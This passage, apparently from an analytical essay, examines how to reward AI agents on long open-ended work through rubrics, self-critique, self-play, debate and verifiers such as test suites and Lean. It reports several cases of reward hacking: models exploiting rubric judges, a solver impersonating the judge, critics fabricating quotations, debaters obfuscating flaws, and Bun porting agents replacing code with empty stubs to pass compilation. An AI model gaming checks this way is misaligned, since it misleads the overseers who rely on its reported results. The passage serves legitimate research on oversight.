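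JEV often did steps in the wrong order. When told to put a heated mug on a table, for example, it would put the cold mug down straight away. It completed 70.8% of tasks with two independent goals but only 14.7% of tasks in which one goal had to come first. Yet it seemed able to identify the right step. When it could take a shortcut like this, it gave the necessary step (such as going to the microwave) a probability of 14.6%, but that rose to 77.6% when the researchers deleted the easier goal from the instruction.

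The researchers then asked JEV to score actions in recorded episodes. In one, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. When JEV was given only the steps up to each action, it scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. When it was given the whole episode, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. The scores also depended on the wording of the question. JEV scored actions that achieved a goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked whether the action had helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed, since every action in an episode shares the same outcome.

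These scores improved training. For each action, the researchers added a term to the signal that the agent gets from the final result:

training signal = outcome signal + 0.5 × (action's score − group average)

With outcome rewards alone, a small Qwen model completed 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks, and adding the action scores raised this to 82.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, its success rate was 56.8% without the action scores and 71.4% with them. Scoring all the actions cost $22 to $30 per training run. When the scoring question was whether the task would succeed, the ALFWorld success rate was only 69.3%, lower than with outcome rewards alone.

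The comparison is slightly loose because the outcome-reward figures come from an earlier paper. JEV was also a separate model that stayed fixed during training, so the agent wasn't grading itself. The main limitation for long work is that the episodes had at most 30 actions and a clear ending. Anyone who reads the whole mug episode can see that the mug ended up hot and in the cabinet, but someone who reads the full record of a six-week research project may still not know whether its conclusion is true.

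### Self-graded work with no right answer

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has used self-critique on open-ended work. On its website, Kimi gives writing a research report as a typical task without a verifiable reward. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model graded such work during its own training:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to judge from data about which responses are preferable.
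2. It wrote several responses to an open-ended request.
3. Acting as critic, the same model compared the responses in pairs. It used rubrics, or lists of criteria, that covered general values, known tricks for earning reward, and points that staff had written for particular kinds of request. It could weigh most criteria against its own judgment.
4. The resulting preferences served as the reward.
5. Meanwhile, the model's attempts at tasks with checkable answers kept updating the critic.

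Step 5 is meant to stop the critic from drifting. It relies on the carry-over that Amodei expects, since getting better at judging mathematics and code would also have to make the critic better at judging reports. The account of the method claims broad gains, including in creative writing, but gives no figures. A failed test can train a critic to discount a confident explanation of broken code, but it is harder to see how it could train the critic to judge whether a market study addressed the right question.

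Rubrics make a judge's standard explicit, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* how an agent can exploit them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Another model checked each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Afterwards, three much stronger models checked answers against the same criteria.

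At each stage of training, the researchers took the criteria the agent had newly learned to satisfy and calculated the share that all three strong models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

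By the end, most of the progress the weak judge counted wasn't real. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. The judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted any statement on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

Even applying the rubric perfectly would not have been enough. When the three strong models used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained version on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics rewarded this because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and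 other things it should avoid. An answer could therefore score about 0.9 even if it contained every mistake listed in the rubric.

This study used a separate judge, so it doesn't measure self-grading directly. Self-grading is unlikely to be safer, though. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that found stronger evaluators may not confirm gains on self-graded rubrics. The reference judges were also models, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

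One result, more encouraging for self-critique, suggests that a developer could use the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop training. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much lower a probability the model assigned those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the strong models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. But the gap tracks how well the model meets the rubric, so it would not show that the rubric leaves out something important.

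Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at random in each training step.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.
- *Reward Engine* tests a reward on counterexamples before use, and tests every repair on the cases collected so far.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when an agent starts to exploit them.

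Most of these methods make known weaknesses easier to find or harder to exploit. To fix a weakness, a person or model must still identify high-scoring outputs that are bad, which is the original difficulty with checking a six-week project.

### Self-play and the executor

Self-play goes further than self-critique because the model also makes up its own tasks. Absolute Zero (2025), for example, uses one model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program, records the output and rejects the task if the program fails. As the solver, the model has to predict the output, and its answer is checked against the interpreter's record. In other versions of the task, the solver finds an input that gives a stated output, or writes a program to fit some examples.

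The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is

0 if the solver always or never succeeds; otherwise 1 − the solver's success rate

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The proposer therefore learns to set hard tasks that the solver can sometimes complete, which are the most useful for training. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks, and no human has to write them.

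The same loop works for software engineering. The proposer takes a working program and plants a bug that makes a test fail. The solver tries to repair the program, and the tests show whether the repair worked. Self-play can supply an endless stream of tasks, but the standard for judging every round comes from outside the self-play, from an executor or a fixed rule.

A model judge would be a poor replacement for the interpreter. On hard items in the AgentHorizon benchmark, the GPT-5.5 judge accepted 10% of wrong outputs and 71.8% of correct ones. If its errors were independent and the proposer set an impossible task, the judge would accept at least one of eight attempts 57% of the time. The proposer's average reward would be about 0.47, not much less than the 0.58 it would get for a task the solver can do half the time. The solver's reward on the impossible task would come entirely from wrong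 answers that the judge accepted.

### Debate as a standard for open-ended claims

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, partly as a way to judge claims that no program can check. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, which may be a person, and the winner is rewarded. Debate depends on Christiano's point that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find one. The reward gives each model a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument.

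*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic disputes one step, saying that a library function behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs another version. The judge can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

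Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels, there are 10,000 basic claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down, so the judge checks only one of them. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power could settle far harder problems this way, assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power.

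Real debaters don't, and this leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. But the dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but to say which, it would have to factor the number, and that could be practically impossible. If the ranges are repeatedly split into ten, for four levels in total, a guess would be right one time in 10,000.

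Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also emerged naturally in earlier experiments, and a long project has many places where it could occur. The cancellation study might rest on 200 small decisions about data. A critic may be quite sure the result is wrong, because it contradicts everything else known about the company, yet be unable to say which decision caused the error.

In their reply, the prover still splits its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, its reward is proportional to the size of the estimator's error. The argument continues from that subclaim until it reaches a simple claim, which a person judges.

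If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, and the estimator can win without finding the flaw.

The guarantee that an honest prover will win rests on strong assumptions:

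- The prover can answer every subclaim that might come up.
- People judge the basic claims correctly.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. If ten subclaims must all be true, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 10. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, which would be a very faint signal to learn from. The upper limit on the estimator's computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level, which is about a billion when q = 10.

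The protocol rejects a correct claim that has no stable argument, which is safe but would penalise some good research. A cancellation study could be stable if it reaches the same conclusion from payment records, interviews and a price trial, but not if it depends on a single decision about which customers to exclude. The theory is also still changing, since a July 2026 version corrected an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

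### What debate experiments have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but helped much less reliably when the judge could see everything. Long projects may be closer to the first case, because a judge with only an hour can't read six weeks of work.

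*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its answer, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Adding a critic improved the weaker model's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by about 14 to 16 points on a combined measure of accuracy under the main prompts, and made no difference in the other two.

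Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right answers it rejected. This is useful for training, where false acceptances tend to do more harm than false rejections. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so one independent critique would have been enough. The researchers point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

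Carro and colleagues also tested human judges on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

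These are real improvements for people who began with many false beliefs, but guessing would score 50%. A reward that is right 57.6% of the time would be a weak training signal, and debaters could learn to make it less accurate. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

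The most relevant experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed throughout training, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the ordinary set-up, the solver's reward, r, was the fraction of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour. In debate, another copy of the model criticised each solution and received a reward of 1 − r.

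| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions before a third of the training was over, and its accuracy then declined. A developer working on open-ended tasks would have no answer key for deciding when to stop training, so avoiding this collapse matters more than gaining two points of accuracy.

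But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think judge hacking is likely by default without such limits. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because that earned more reward. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters. A rebuttal by the solver helped in that case, which suggests that rebuttals matter more in training, or with weak judges, than Elasky and colleagues found.

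The experiment is also relevant to Kimi K2, whose critic compares responses in pairs. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of using debate, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than with single solutions. The same may not happen with Kimi K2, because its critic has rubrics and keeps changing during training.

This work was all in mathematics, where an invented error is fairly easy to expose. The researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no objective answer exists. A 150-word limit would also seriously hinder a critic that has to explain a subtle flaw in a six-week study.

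### A six-week project with nothing to run

For the cancellation study, self-critique would be most useful before anyone else sees the work. The agent could count the customers again, look for contradictions between chapters and drop claims that the data don't support. Training could make these checks routine, much as DeepSeek did for proofs, but it could also make the agent increasingly certain of a wrong explanation.

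Self-play could supply practice if the proposer built its own executor. It might simulate a company in which failed card payments cause most cancellations, and give the solver only the records that such a company would have. A program could then compare the solver's conclusion with the planted cause. This would produce thousands of long investigations with known answers. But simulated customers behave only as the proposer programmed them to, so the agent would get no practice with causes that the model can't come up with. A real study also has to produce recommendations, and the simulation would score those using the proposer's assumptions about how customers react.

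Debate could reduce the time experts spend checking real projects. Suppose each debate ends in a narrow dispute that an expert can settle in 15 minutes, such as whether the agent left out everyone who cancelled in the first month. The 8,000 rollouts imagined earlier would then take 2,000 hours, or 250 working days, instead of 8,000 days. This seems to be the largest saving any of these methods offers for open-ended work, but it assumes that the critic can find the decisive flaw and that the expert can judge it without the surrounding context. An expert can check in a few minutes who was excluded, but if the critic objects that the company should have studied its pricing instead, the dispute may never narrow to something she can look up.

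## Which replies hold for four kinds of multi-week work?

The study of why customers cancel is only one kind of multi-week work, and replies that fail for it may hold for another kind. Five questions help to predict which ones will:

1. Is there a certificate or a reference? With a formal proof, or an older program that does the same job, a machine can supply much of the verdict.
2. Which properties can someone check in pieces? Those pieces can earn rewards without a review of the whole.
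3. Which errors show only after delivery? Training has already handed out the reward by the time they appear.
4. What does one trustworthy check cost? A customer pays for it once, but a developer pays for it thousands of times.
5. Could an agent learn to fool the check? If so, the check's accuracy at the start of training says little about its accuracy later.

A software port, a mathematical proof, an empirical study and a business plan give very different answers.

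### Porting a large program

Bun is a popular program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It used to be written mainly in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and developed Claude, so he has an interest in the port looking successful.

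The port had an excellent reference because the old program already defined the right behaviour. Bun's tests were also in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that none of the tests were skipped or deleted, and that he confirmed they were running.

The agents worked in stages, each with its own check:

1. One copy of Claude translated a file. Two others looked for bugs and for differences from the original, and another applied their corrections.
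2. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time.
3. They got the program's separate commands to start.
4. They fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

The early stages left many problems for the later ones to find. When stage 1 ended, two reviewers had examined every line of new code, but none of it worked yet. The first full test runs then failed in 972 test files, and the agents reduced that number to 23 in two days.

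The reviewers still found errors that the compiler missed. In one case, the new code handed memory to a library that would free it later, but Rust freed the same memory immediately, so the program would have freed it twice. The reviewing copy saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before the port began. He read the resulting guides, monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He also read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig original, though he doesn't claim that anyone read all of the roughly one million new lines.

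In one case, Sumner intervened because agents had gamed a check. Told to make every package compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the problem stopped within hours. An agent rewarded only for code that compiles would have learned to write stand-ins. The test suite is much harder to pass with fake code, but the lookup-table compiler in SpecBench shows that an agent can sometimes do it. A developer who now used this port as a training task would also have to stop agents from copying the published Rust version.

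By 8 July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig both added a file to a list and checked the result. The Rust translation put both steps inside a check that runs only in the developers' version, so the version that users received didn't add the file. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

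Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests missed too many bugs in the Zig code to be sufficient for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He is right that the tests have gaps, since they missed all 19 regressions. But a port only has to behave as well as the original, so an old bug that both versions share isn't a failure of the port. The Rust compiler also checks for the memory bugs that prompted the port, though its guarantees are weaker in the roughly 4% of the code that is in blocks marked "unsafe".

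Later releases make it harder to count the port's defects. The port reached ordinary users on 20 August in *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed at least five regressions from that release. One made the program fail to delete a folder with its contents, and another stopped Macs from finding some addresses on private networks. It is unclear from the release notes whether the port caused them, and 1.4 also added many new features that could have. The two regressions fixed a day later in *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) came from 1.4.1, so they are not evidence against the port.

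Outside users give some support. Prisma, which runs Bun in its hosting service, found that the Rust version behaved better than the stable release under Prisma's own conditions, but said the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, which suggests the port was already running on a very large number of machines.

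The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, including the agents' reviews of each other. Running the full test suite once costs far less. A full run has 142 batches across the six platforms, which takes a lot of machine time but no expert time. Bun's servers ran tests on 135 versions during the port. Writing the tests was the expensive part, and Bun's developers had already done that over several years for other reasons.

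Few programs have tests this thorough. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three things another team would need: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend heavily on a model without knowing how well it will work. He also quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who says the model is at its best on hard, focused tasks "with clear reward functions". Bun belongs to the easiest of Greenblatt's three levels, tasks an agent can check as it works. Training on a thousand ports would require finding or writing a thousand good test suites. A developer could extend them with little effort by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, but this isn't possible for software that has no predecessor.

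### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

A smaller release in August covered ten problems that had been open for ten years or more, with solutions produced by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript together with Lean files that contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Anyone can download the files and run them with almost no human work, so outsiders don't have to trust OpenAI about whether the steps follow. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical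 computer science* that the model generated the arguments but that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, so making the proofs checkable still took some human work.

A specialist has to check any manuscript that lacks a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier attempt at ten research-level problems, says that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. Suppose a specialist needs three days to referee one manuscript, but only half a day to confirm that a Lean theorem states what the manuscript claims. Refereeing 722 manuscripts would take 2,166 days, or nearly nine person-years. If they all had Lean proofs, specialists would need 361 days. Both review times are invented, and some fields would need much longer.

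Formal proofs also remove most of the danger in choosing the best of many attempts. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success before announcing the ten. With Lean proofs, that number hardly affects whether the ten are correct, because the check almost never accepts a wrong proof, however many attempts fail. It matters a great deal when there are no formal proofs and a reviewer has to judge the manuscripts. If 10% of a model's manuscripts are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, half of the accepted manuscripts will be wrong.

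Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they wanted. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0 instead of −2. This makes it easy to prove in Lean that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A definition can be so strict that nothing satisfies it, and then any theorem about "every" such object is true but worthless. A proof may also rely on an added axiom that assumes the result. A search for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, would miss this, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem relies on.

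An agent in training could learn to exploit each of these gaps. If the agent writes its own formal statements, it can earn the same reward for proving an easier theorem that resembles the original. A developer can prevent this by having experts write and check the statements beforehand, and each statement can then be reused for any number of rollouts. People may discover errors in an informal proof much later, for example when someone tries to build on it.

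Lean can't be used to judge a theorem's importance, because it accepts trivial theorems as well as deep ones. OpenAI's August results largely avoided this problem because mathematicians had chosen the problems long before, two of them from a well-known list by Paul Erdős. When an agent makes up its own conjectures, somebody has to decide which of its theorems are worth knowing.

### Empirical research

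Two studies give opposite impressions of agents as researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures, as judged by fixed measures.

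Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers measured success. When the measure is set in advance, somebody has already done part of the research by choosing a problem and deciding what counts as an improvement. Suppose a model invents citations, and the measure is the share of its citations that don't exist. An agent can try fifty ideas, measure each one and keep the best. With an open question, it would also have to decide whether invented citations are the real problem, how to measure them, which comparison is fair and what the results mean. The original authors could judge all of those choices.

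The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would have done well on a test of whether the experiments ran, since they completed the engineering. If experts had reviewed the ten mitigations as research papers, they might have rejected some for being unoriginal or poorly explained. Researchers would have to score the same outputs both ways to find out how much of the gap comes from the measure. The tasks were also different, and two rejections are very little evidence, since an agent whose results experts accept half the time would still have two in a row rejected a quarter of the time.

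Fixed measures suit training, but a model can game them. In the citation example, a model would get a perfect score if it stopped citing anything. A second measure, such as whether the answers still support their claims with sources, would catch this. Each new research problem needs its own measures, and someone has to look for ways to game them each time.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the evidence behind agents' research an outsider could inspect. They screened 125 works on automated research, mostly in AI and machine learning, and coded 24 working systems in detail.

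| What the public record contains | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or records of the runs, needed to reproduce a result | 38% |
| Any method for checking that a result is new | 38% |

Nine of the systems were supposed to run a full research cycle on their own, using results to guide new experiments. In seven of them, the cycle only reran experiments mechanically, and in an eighth, only the system's developers claimed there was a real check. The ninth had an externally validated check, but the system predates agents built on language models. Ding and colleagues warn that their two coders agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about released files. A system may also have undergone checks that its developers never published.

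The missing records matter because an agent can run an experiment many times and report only the best result. Suppose a new training method has no effect at all, and the agent tests it with 20 different random seeds. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one run looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The code for the successful run would be genuine, and a reviewer who reran it with the same seed would get the same result. Only a record of the other 19 runs would reveal the problem. A developer who owns the computer environment can log every run automatically, so this is one of the easier weaknesses to fix in training.

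Physical experiments provide a stronger check, but someone still has to interpret the readings. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds, though critics later questioned how it had identified the materials. Ding and colleagues also mention ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Current models are surely better judges, but a model that has only a written report can't check what the experiment produced.

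Experts can check an empirical project's code, statistics and citations separately, but they can't easily check the fairness of the comparison or the value of the question that way. They may learn only after publication that a result doesn't replicate or that someone published the same idea years ago. A trustworthy check takes anywhere from a few minutes of computing for a predefined measure to weeks of work for an independent replication.

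### A plan whose merit shows months later

Suppose a company asks an agent for a plan to launch a cheaper version of its product. The agent does six weeks' worth of research, then recommends a price, a set of features and a schedule. Nobody will know for about a year whether the plan was good. The verdict on this case is based on the five questions, not on an evaluation of agents on such plans.

There is no certificate, and the closest thing to a reference is what happened to similar products at other companies. The plan fails most of Wei's five conditions for easy checking. Sales figures eventually give an objective result, but they depend on much more than the plan, including luck, rivals and the people who carry it out. If 60% of good plans and 40% of poor ones meet their sales target, then sales as a verifier have a − f = 0.2. It would take about 97 launches of good plans and 97 of poor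 ones to have an 80% chance of showing that good plans do better, at the usual 5% significance level.

The developer can't obtain most of those results anyway. If an agent writes eight plans for the same launch, the company can carry out only one, so the other seven have no outcome. Group Relative Policy Optimization needs a reward for every rollout, but only the plan carried out would get one, a year later. The company's archives have the same gap because they record outcomes for only the plans it chose. An agent may also know from its initial training how a famous launch ended, in which case a good score would reflect memory rather than judgment.

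Reviewers can check some parts quickly by confirming the competitors' prices, recalculating the forecast, and asking whether the company has enough engineers for the schedule. A trial can settle narrow questions within days. If 5% of visitors buy at the current price, the company would have to show each price to about 8,200 visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. The company would learn how many visitors buy on their first visit, but not whether customers on the expensive version will switch to the cheap one or whether a rival will cut its price.

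The most damaging errors are likely to be among those that show up late. For example, a heavy introductory discount can bring in many customers in the first month who leave in the sixth. If a developer couldn't wait a year and based the reward on first-month sales, training would favour such discounts. An agent could also propose modest targets that almost any launch would meet.

Reviewing the plan before launch avoids the delay, but the check then rests on reviewers' opinions. Three experienced managers might spend a day each on one plan and still disagree, and they can't know how it will turn out any better than its author can. An agent trained on their approval would learn what managers find convincing. Stronger models might be better at forecasting, and practice on questions whose answers are known within days might improve their judgment of longer ones. This would be the kind of carry-over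 Amodei hopes for, but a developer would need many years of results to confirm it for plans like this one.

A company can still use an agent's plan, because its managers already approve plans without knowing how they will turn out. The difficulty is training the next agent to write better plans.

### Verdicts on the five replies

In the table, "holds" means a reply would give a developer an affordable reward that covers most of what matters in the work and that agents couldn't easily exploit. "Holds in part" means it would do so for a substantial part of the work, or only with help from another check. "Fails" means the main judgment would remain as hard as before. E marks verdicts based mainly on evidence, and I marks those based mainly on inference.

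| Reply | Software port | Mathematics | Empirical research | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than doing | Holds (E): tests and an old version exist | Holds in part (E): true with a formal proof and a checked statement | Holds in part (E): true for set measures, not for open questions | Fails (I): results take months and depend on luck |
| People or models can check the work in pieces | Holds (E): files first, then tests of the whole | Holds (E): Lean checks every step | Holds in part (E): sound engineering can still give a rejected result | Holds in part (I): covers facts and sums, not success |
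| Verifiers improve with the agents | Holds in part (I): better reviewers, but test gaps remain | Holds in part (E): DeepSeek's verifier improved on contest-style proofs | Holds in part (I): better reruns, but few known answers | Fails (I): too few outcomes to correct the judge |
| Stronger models can grade weaker ones | Holds in part (I): useful for code quality | Holds in part (E): worked for a small model, but the best has no superior | Holds in part (I): finds flaws but can't replace new data | Holds in part (I): may spot bad plans, can't confirm good ones |
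| Agents can learn from self-critique or self-play | Holds in part (E): reviewing copies found bugs, but tests decided | Holds in part (E): works with a proof checker, which can't judge importance | Holds in part (I): finds slips and gives simulated practice | Fails (I): simulated customers follow the agent's assumptions |

Even the marks that rest on evidence need some extrapolation. The Bun port shows that tests and reviewing agents were good enough for one company to accept one program, but nobody trained an agent on the results. The evidence on stronger graders and DeepSeek's verifier comes from training, but on problems much shorter than a research manuscript. The marks for empirical research depend heavily on two studies with different tasks and measures of success. All five marks for the business plan are inferences, though a developer with records of several hundred plans and their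 outcomes could test some of them.
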